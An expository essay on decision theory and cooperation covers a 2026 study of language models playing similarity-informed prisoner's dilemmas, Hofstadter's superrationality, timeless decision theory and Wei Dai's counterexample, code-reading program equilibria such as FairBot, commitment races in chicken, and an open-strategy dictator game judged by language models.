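Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own*, tested how language models respond to information about similarity. The August 2026 paper covers nine models and five games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, the traveller's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken. In the main experiment, each model played a single prisoner's dilemma after learning that its similarity to the other player was 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%. The researchers collected ten decisions for each score. When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a score, the results were:

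| Model | Cooperation as the score rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always, and becomes complete at a score between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Stays at zero |
| GPT-4o | Mixed throughout, with a slow rise |

Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. The score above which a model should cooperate then depends on what the other player does when it doesn't match. With payoffs of 3 for defecting alone, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone, a model should cooperate above 50% if it expects a non-matching player to defect, but only above 75% if it expects that player to do the opposite of the model's own choice.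 In their written reasoning, most models assumed defection and a few assumed the opposite choice. They mostly presented cooperation as the best way to increase their own payoff and rarely appealed to the common good. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason like a causal decision theorist, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker even at 100%.

Kundu and colleagues also told five of the models which test the score supposedly came from. The tests covered subjects including moral dilemmas, personality, expert knowledge and Newcomblike problems, and two controls used coin tosses and die rolls. The choice of test made little difference. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the random controls as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when a random score reached 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating at high scores when the instructions named no test,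 but kept cooperating when they named one.

The researchers then obtained real similarity scores in two ways. An outside measure, usually the share of answers on which two models agreed, gave low scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. When the models read each other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they gave high scores on every test. On a scale where universal defection earns 1 and universal cooperation earns 2, the models averaged 1.02 with the outside scores from that exam and 1.62 with their own. Outside scores from the moral and personality tests gave averages of 1.73 and 1.71.

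Kundu and colleagues say that their model of similarity-based choice is unlikely to settle how an ideally rational agent should act. A causal theorist who treats a high similarity score as mere correlation would defect at any score, and the experiments don't show that this is a mistake. They also cite Anthropic's finding, from its 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models tend to have attitudes more favourable to EDT. But the models' training text probably includes the philosophical arguments for both sides, so these attitudes are weak independent evidence for EDT. A TDT agent would also ask where the score came from. Two models may have given the same answers in the past for unrelated reasons, as when a player defects and a piece of paper says "Defect". For a TDT agent, a high score is a reason to cooperate only to the extent that it makes shared reasoning more likely.

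## Agents that reason about each other

Kundu and colleagues told their language models how similar they were to the other player, whereas the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter left twenty of his friends to judge this for themselves. In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), he describes a letter he sent them in 1983. Each friend had to choose once, without consulting anyone, whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice would apply in a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of the other nineteen. In each game, two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each. If only one player defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each friend would therefore collect $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

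Hofstadter hoped that the friends would all cooperate. He argued that if reason gives an answer to the puzzle, it gives the same answer to everyone who reasons properly, just as any two schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 both get 39. The friends would then all send the same reply, and each would get $57 if they all cooperated but only $19 if they all defected. By his definition, superrational players also count on one another to reason this way. He answered readers who suspected magic by describing a pile of sealed envelopes that hold other people's answers to the division. A pupil who first gets 49, then checks her work and gets 39, changes her mind about what is in the envelopes without changing their contents.

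Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated. Each defector earned $43 and each cooperator earned $15. One of the six cooperated because of a coin toss, and another because he did not want a magazine to report that he had defected.

The LessWrong post *Hofstadter's Superrationality* finds the core of TDT in Hofstadter's remark that his letter called for reasoning and not for choice. Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal version of superrationality, but adds that it produces cooperation only "under certain circumstances". Hofstadter assumed that the puzzle has one rational answer and that clever people will find it. A causal theorist can accept both assumptions and conclude that clever people defect. TDT instead asks how many of the other players run the agent's computation. Let s be that share, and let c be the share of the remaining players who cooperate whatever she does. Her average payoff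 per game is

Cooperate: 3s + 3(1 − s)c

Defect: s + (1 − s)(1 + 4c)

She should cooperate if 2s is greater than (1 − s)(1 + c). This means s must be above 1/3 if all the remaining players defect, and above 1/2 if they all cooperate. Hofstadter quotes two defectors who argued that defecting pays more whatever the others do, and another who argued that his choice would not affect theirs. A TDT agent who expected most of the group to think along these lines would have defected too, because the other players' cleverness gives her no reason to cooperate if they don't reason as she does.

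Small doubts about each of the other players can also add up. Bob Wolf, a mathematician friend of Hofstadter's, devised a game in which twenty former classmates each sit alone with a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. A player who treats the others as independent should refrain only if the chance that all nineteen refrain is above 10%, so each of them must be at least 88.6% likely to do so. Hofstadter worried that a player who noticed herself wavering would infer that the others were wavering too, and would waver more. TDT agents who know that they all run the same computation would refrain, because they will either all refrain and get $1,000 each or all push and get $100 each.

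### Wei Dai's counterexample

In the discussion of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Wei Dai described a game in which a causal agent does better than a timeless one. Omega owns two AIs that follow TDT and cannot rewrite themselves. You enter a third AI that you designed, and Omega shows its source code to the other two. Two of the three then play a single prisoner's dilemma without knowing which opponent they have. If both cooperate, each gets 5, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0.

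Suppose you enter a CDT agent. Each of Omega's AIs has an even chance of facing the other one, which will choose as it does, and of facing yours, which will defect. Its options are worth

Cooperate: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5

Defect: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

so it cooperates, and your agent gets 6. If you enter a TDT agent, everyone cooperates and yours gets 5. You should therefore enter the CDT agent, whichever theory you follow yourself. Dai added that if you had to play in person and could rewrite yourself, you would turn yourself into an agent that defects. If he is right, TDT is not reflectively consistent.

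The same result holds in a large population where a share s follows TDT and the rest follow CDT. A TDT agent who cooperates averages 5s, and a CDT agent averages 6s + (1 − s) = 5s + 1. The CDT agents stay 1 ahead until s falls below a fifth. Below that share, the TDT agents do better by defecting as well, and everybody gets 1.

Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed reflective consistency only for fair problems, and that this game is not one of them. Defecting earns a causal agent 6 but would earn a timeless agent only 1, because if her computation returned "defect", Omega's AIs would defect too.

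This is correct, but it means that TDT's guarantee of reflective consistency does not cover every game against other TDT agents, although cooperation between such agents is one of the theory's main attractions. Omega's AIs simply follow TDT. Nobody has rigged the game against it, as someone would by punishing Fiona for acting like her own copy. A defender can also point to the players' anonymity. If Omega's AIs knew whom they were facing, they would defect against a CDT entrant, which would then get 1, while a TDT entrant would still get 5.

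Yudkowsky also suggested that Omega's AIs might defect whenever you enter a CDT agent, to give you a reason not to. Carrying out this threat would reduce their average from 2.5 to 1, but if you foresaw it, you would enter a TDT agent and everyone would get 5. In a larger population, timeless agents might also stop cooperating as soon as a noticeable group defected, well before their share fell to a fifth. Yudkowsky was very unsure about this. You might foresee the threat and enter a TDT agent, or the AIs might foresee that you will enter a CDT agent regardless and cooperate. He called this the problem of who acts first and did not solve it.

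### Programs that read each other's code

Players who can read their opponent's code do not need to share a computation to cooperate. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which people submit programs to play for them, and each program reads the other before it acts. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, describes Tennenholtz's example for the prisoner's dilemma: cooperate if the opponent is an exact copy of this program, and otherwise defect. If both people submit it, both programs cooperate. Neither person can gain by submitting something else, because the other's program would respond by defecting. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a *program equilibrium*. Causal theorists can accept this kind of cooperation, since a person's program has an ordinary causal effect on her opponent.

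However, the exact-match program defects if the opponent's code has even one extra space. In 2014 a group that included Yudkowsky published a more tolerant program called FairBot. It searches for a proof, from the axioms of arithmetic, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Two FairBots will not obviously cooperate, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Suppose Ann and Ben each write a FairBot, in different programming languages, and both programs can search for a proof for long enough. Let P be the statement "Both programs cooperate."

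1. Suppose that there is a proof of P. It contains a proof that Ben's program cooperates and a proof that Ann's does.
2. Ann's program finds the proof about Ben's and cooperates. Ben's finds the proof about Ann's and cooperates.
3. Therefore, if there is a proof of P, then P is true. The axioms can prove this, because the first two steps use only the programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms then prove P itself. Each program finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

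Löb's theorem also led the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take the smaller bill. Here it lets two programs rely on each other without an infinite regress.

Against a program that always defects, FairBot defects. A proof that such an opponent cooperates would prove something false, so if the axioms prove only truths, FairBot never finds one. For the same reason, no opponent can ever leave FairBot as the lone cooperator. FairBot does cooperate with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it could safely defect. A variant called PrudentBot also requires a proof, from slightly stronger axioms, that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. With Dai's payoffs, the programs earn:

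| | Against a copy of itself | Against FairBot | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match program | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| FairBot | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Proofs about real programs are hard to find, especially if an opponent's code is written to mislead. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. The top three finishers ignored that code and played at random.

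Programs can also simulate each other instead of relying on proofs, but two programs that do this may never stop. Oesterheld avoids the problem with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, such as 1%, and otherwise simulates the opponent's response to it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 steps on average. The last simulated program cooperates, and every earlier one copies it. An opponent that always defects gains little from the 1% chance, since it averages 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.05, compared with 5 for mutual cooperation.

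Tennenholtz proved a "folk theorem", which roughly states that program equilibria can produce any outcome that gives each player at least as much as she could secure against an opponent determined to hurt her. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) shows that programs relying on simulation can achieve a wide range of these outcomes, but need a shared source of random numbers to achieve all of them. Tennenholtz's theorem does not help players choose between the outcomes. If Ann's program requires $6 out of $10 and Ben's requires $5, neither program finds a proof that the other will accept its terms, and Ann and Ben may both get nothing.

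### Dividing the gains

Yudkowsky wrote in 2009 that timeless decision theory (TDT) worked only where the other agents' choices depended on the agent's own choice and nothing else, either because the problem stipulates this or because the agents are in symmetrical positions. In the twin dilemma, symmetry leaves only one reasonable bargain. Two agents with different resources and aims may both prefer any of hundreds of bargains to no deal, but disagree about which is best.

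Robin Hanson gave Yudkowsky an example with more players, in which ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them form a coalition and take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer an eighth each to the four who got nothing, keeping a quarter each. All six members of the new coalition gain. But two of those with an eighth can then join the four who have nothing and take a sixth each. No division is safe, because nine agents can always outvote anyone who has a slice and share it among themselves. Ideal selfish agents would abandon even an equal split, which appeals to many people, unless something made them refuse a better offer.

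Oesterheld proposes a rule for cooperation between distant agents who cannot bargain. They should all maximise the same weighted sum of everybody's utilities, with weights that give each agent the same gain from the compromise. The rule requires comparing gains between agents, which Oesterheld grants is difficult but assumes for now is possible.

### Racing to commit

When agents want different bargains, each can gain by committing first. Yudkowsky compared some of these strategies to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken, and said he would not try them in real life. Suppose two drivers, Ann and Ben, head towards each other. Each gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 4. If Ann visibly throws away her wheel, she can no longer swerve, so Ben does best to swerve and Ann gets 4. Ben can reason the same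 way, so each wants to throw their wheel away first.

Suppose that both must decide at the same moment whether to throw. A driver who keeps her wheel will swerve either way. If q is the probability that the other driver throws, the options are worth

Throw: (1 − q) × 4 + q × 0 = 4 − 4q

Keep: (1 − q) × 3 + q × 2 = 3 − q

Throwing away the wheel is better for a driver if q, the probability that the other driver does so, is below a third. If both drivers reason like this, they settle on throwing with probability one third. They then average about 2.67 each, less than the 3 they would each get if both kept their wheels, and they crash in one game out of nine.

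TDT agents who know that they run the same computation avoid this. They always choose the same probability q, so each averages 3 − 3q². This is highest when q is 0, so both keep their wheels. The race is therefore a problem for agents who understand each other well but don't reason alike, such as AIs from two rival developers.

Agents who can predict each other can have the same race to commit in their heads before either acts. If Ann can predict Ben, he gains by going straight whatever he expects her to do, because she will foresee this and swerve. Ann gains in the same way if he can predict her. Each is therefore tempted to settle on "straight" before working out what the other will do, and greater intelligence doesn't protect them. In Slepnev's number game, the program that could simulate its opponent got $1, while its opponent got $9. Contributors to LessWrong have called such contests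 "commitment races" since at least 2019.

Resolving always to choose before learning about others helps an agent in some games but not in all. It helps in Oesterheld's variant of Hofstadter's game, where a postal worker who predicts almost perfectly tells each participant that nearly all the others will defect. The news breaks the correlation between their choices, so they all defect. Participants who had resolved to ignore the news could have cooperated. In chicken, however, two drivers who resolve to go straight and ignore all news about each other will crash.

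Ann might instead swerve only some of the time when Ben has thrown away his wheel. If she swerves with a probability of 74%, he averages 0.74 × 4 = 2.96 by throwing it away, slightly less than the 3 he gets by keeping it. If he throws it away anyway, she averages 1.48 instead of the 2 she would get by always swerving. The policy deters Ben only if he learns of it before he commits. If he has already decided not to consider her policies, they are again competing to commit first, but at an earlier stage.

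### The open-strategy dictator game

Glass's August 2026 paper replaces programs with short documents in plain English. One player, the dictator, receives 60 units and must either split them equally with the other player, the recipient, or take them all. Before deciding, the dictator sees the recipient's document. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, works out what the dictator's own document implies in that case. Glass entered nine strategies and had each one act as dictator towards all nine, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions.

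He measures the utility of an amount v as ln(1 + v), so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Sharing gives each player 3.43, while taking gives the dictator 4.11 and the recipient nothing. The dictator therefore gives up 0.68 by sharing, and the recipient gains about five times as much. The strategies scored as follows:

| Strategy | When it shares as dictator | Total score |
|---|---|---|
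| Mirror | If the recipient would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | If the recipient is cooperative but not unconditionally generous | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | If the recipient would share with an unconditional cooperator | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | If the recipient returns cooperation | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | If the recipient seems cooperative or kind | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | If copies of the recipient would share with one another | 55.62 |
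| Intelligence | If the recipient's decisions depend on whom it faces | 52.86 |
| Generous | Always | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.43 |

For each of the bottom six strategies, some other strategy does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. This is not true of the top three, all of which share conditionally. Two of those three, the coalition and Chivalry, are nevertheless enemies. The coalition takes from unconditional cooperators because they support exploiters, and Chivalry punishes the coalition for this by taking from it.

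When two Mirrors meet, sharing and taking are equally consistent with their documents, since each does whatever the other would do. Löb's theorem settles this question for FairBot. Here the language model chose sharing because it judged such a strategy to be cooperative in nature. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, matched 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, so the results depend little on which model interprets the documents.

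Glass then asks which document an author should submit if she cares about everyone's total welfare. In the first of his two answers, each author takes the other submissions as given and chooses the best reply. He assumes that 40% of authors care only about their own payoff, 20% care only about total welfare, and the rest weigh the two equally. All three groups end up choosing mainly Mirror, Conditional cooperator and the coalition.

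The second answer follows FDT. Altruistic authors face the same problem with the same information, so each chooses as if her choice determined what all of them submit. Glass assigns the whole group a single strategy, lets the other authors adjust, and compares the resulting welfare. The coalition ranks first whether the group makes up 5% or 50% of all authors, and Chivalry and Mirror do almost as well. Generous ranks eighth of nine because self-interested authors adopt strategies that exploit it. Both methods favour altruists who share conditionally, and Glass concludes that this result does not depend on the authors' decision theory.

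The agreement is less surprising given that the other players can read every document. Glass argues that the game rewards functional over causal decision theory, since a causal agent deciding one encounter at a time would always take. But a causal agent writing a document knows that the wording will affect how others treat her, so she too would prefer Mirror to Selfish. The game is closer to Tennenholtz's than to the twin dilemma, where neither player can show the other anything. The result also depends on the payoffs. If every unit were worth the same to a player, sharing would only move units between players, and conditional cooperation would lose its advantage.
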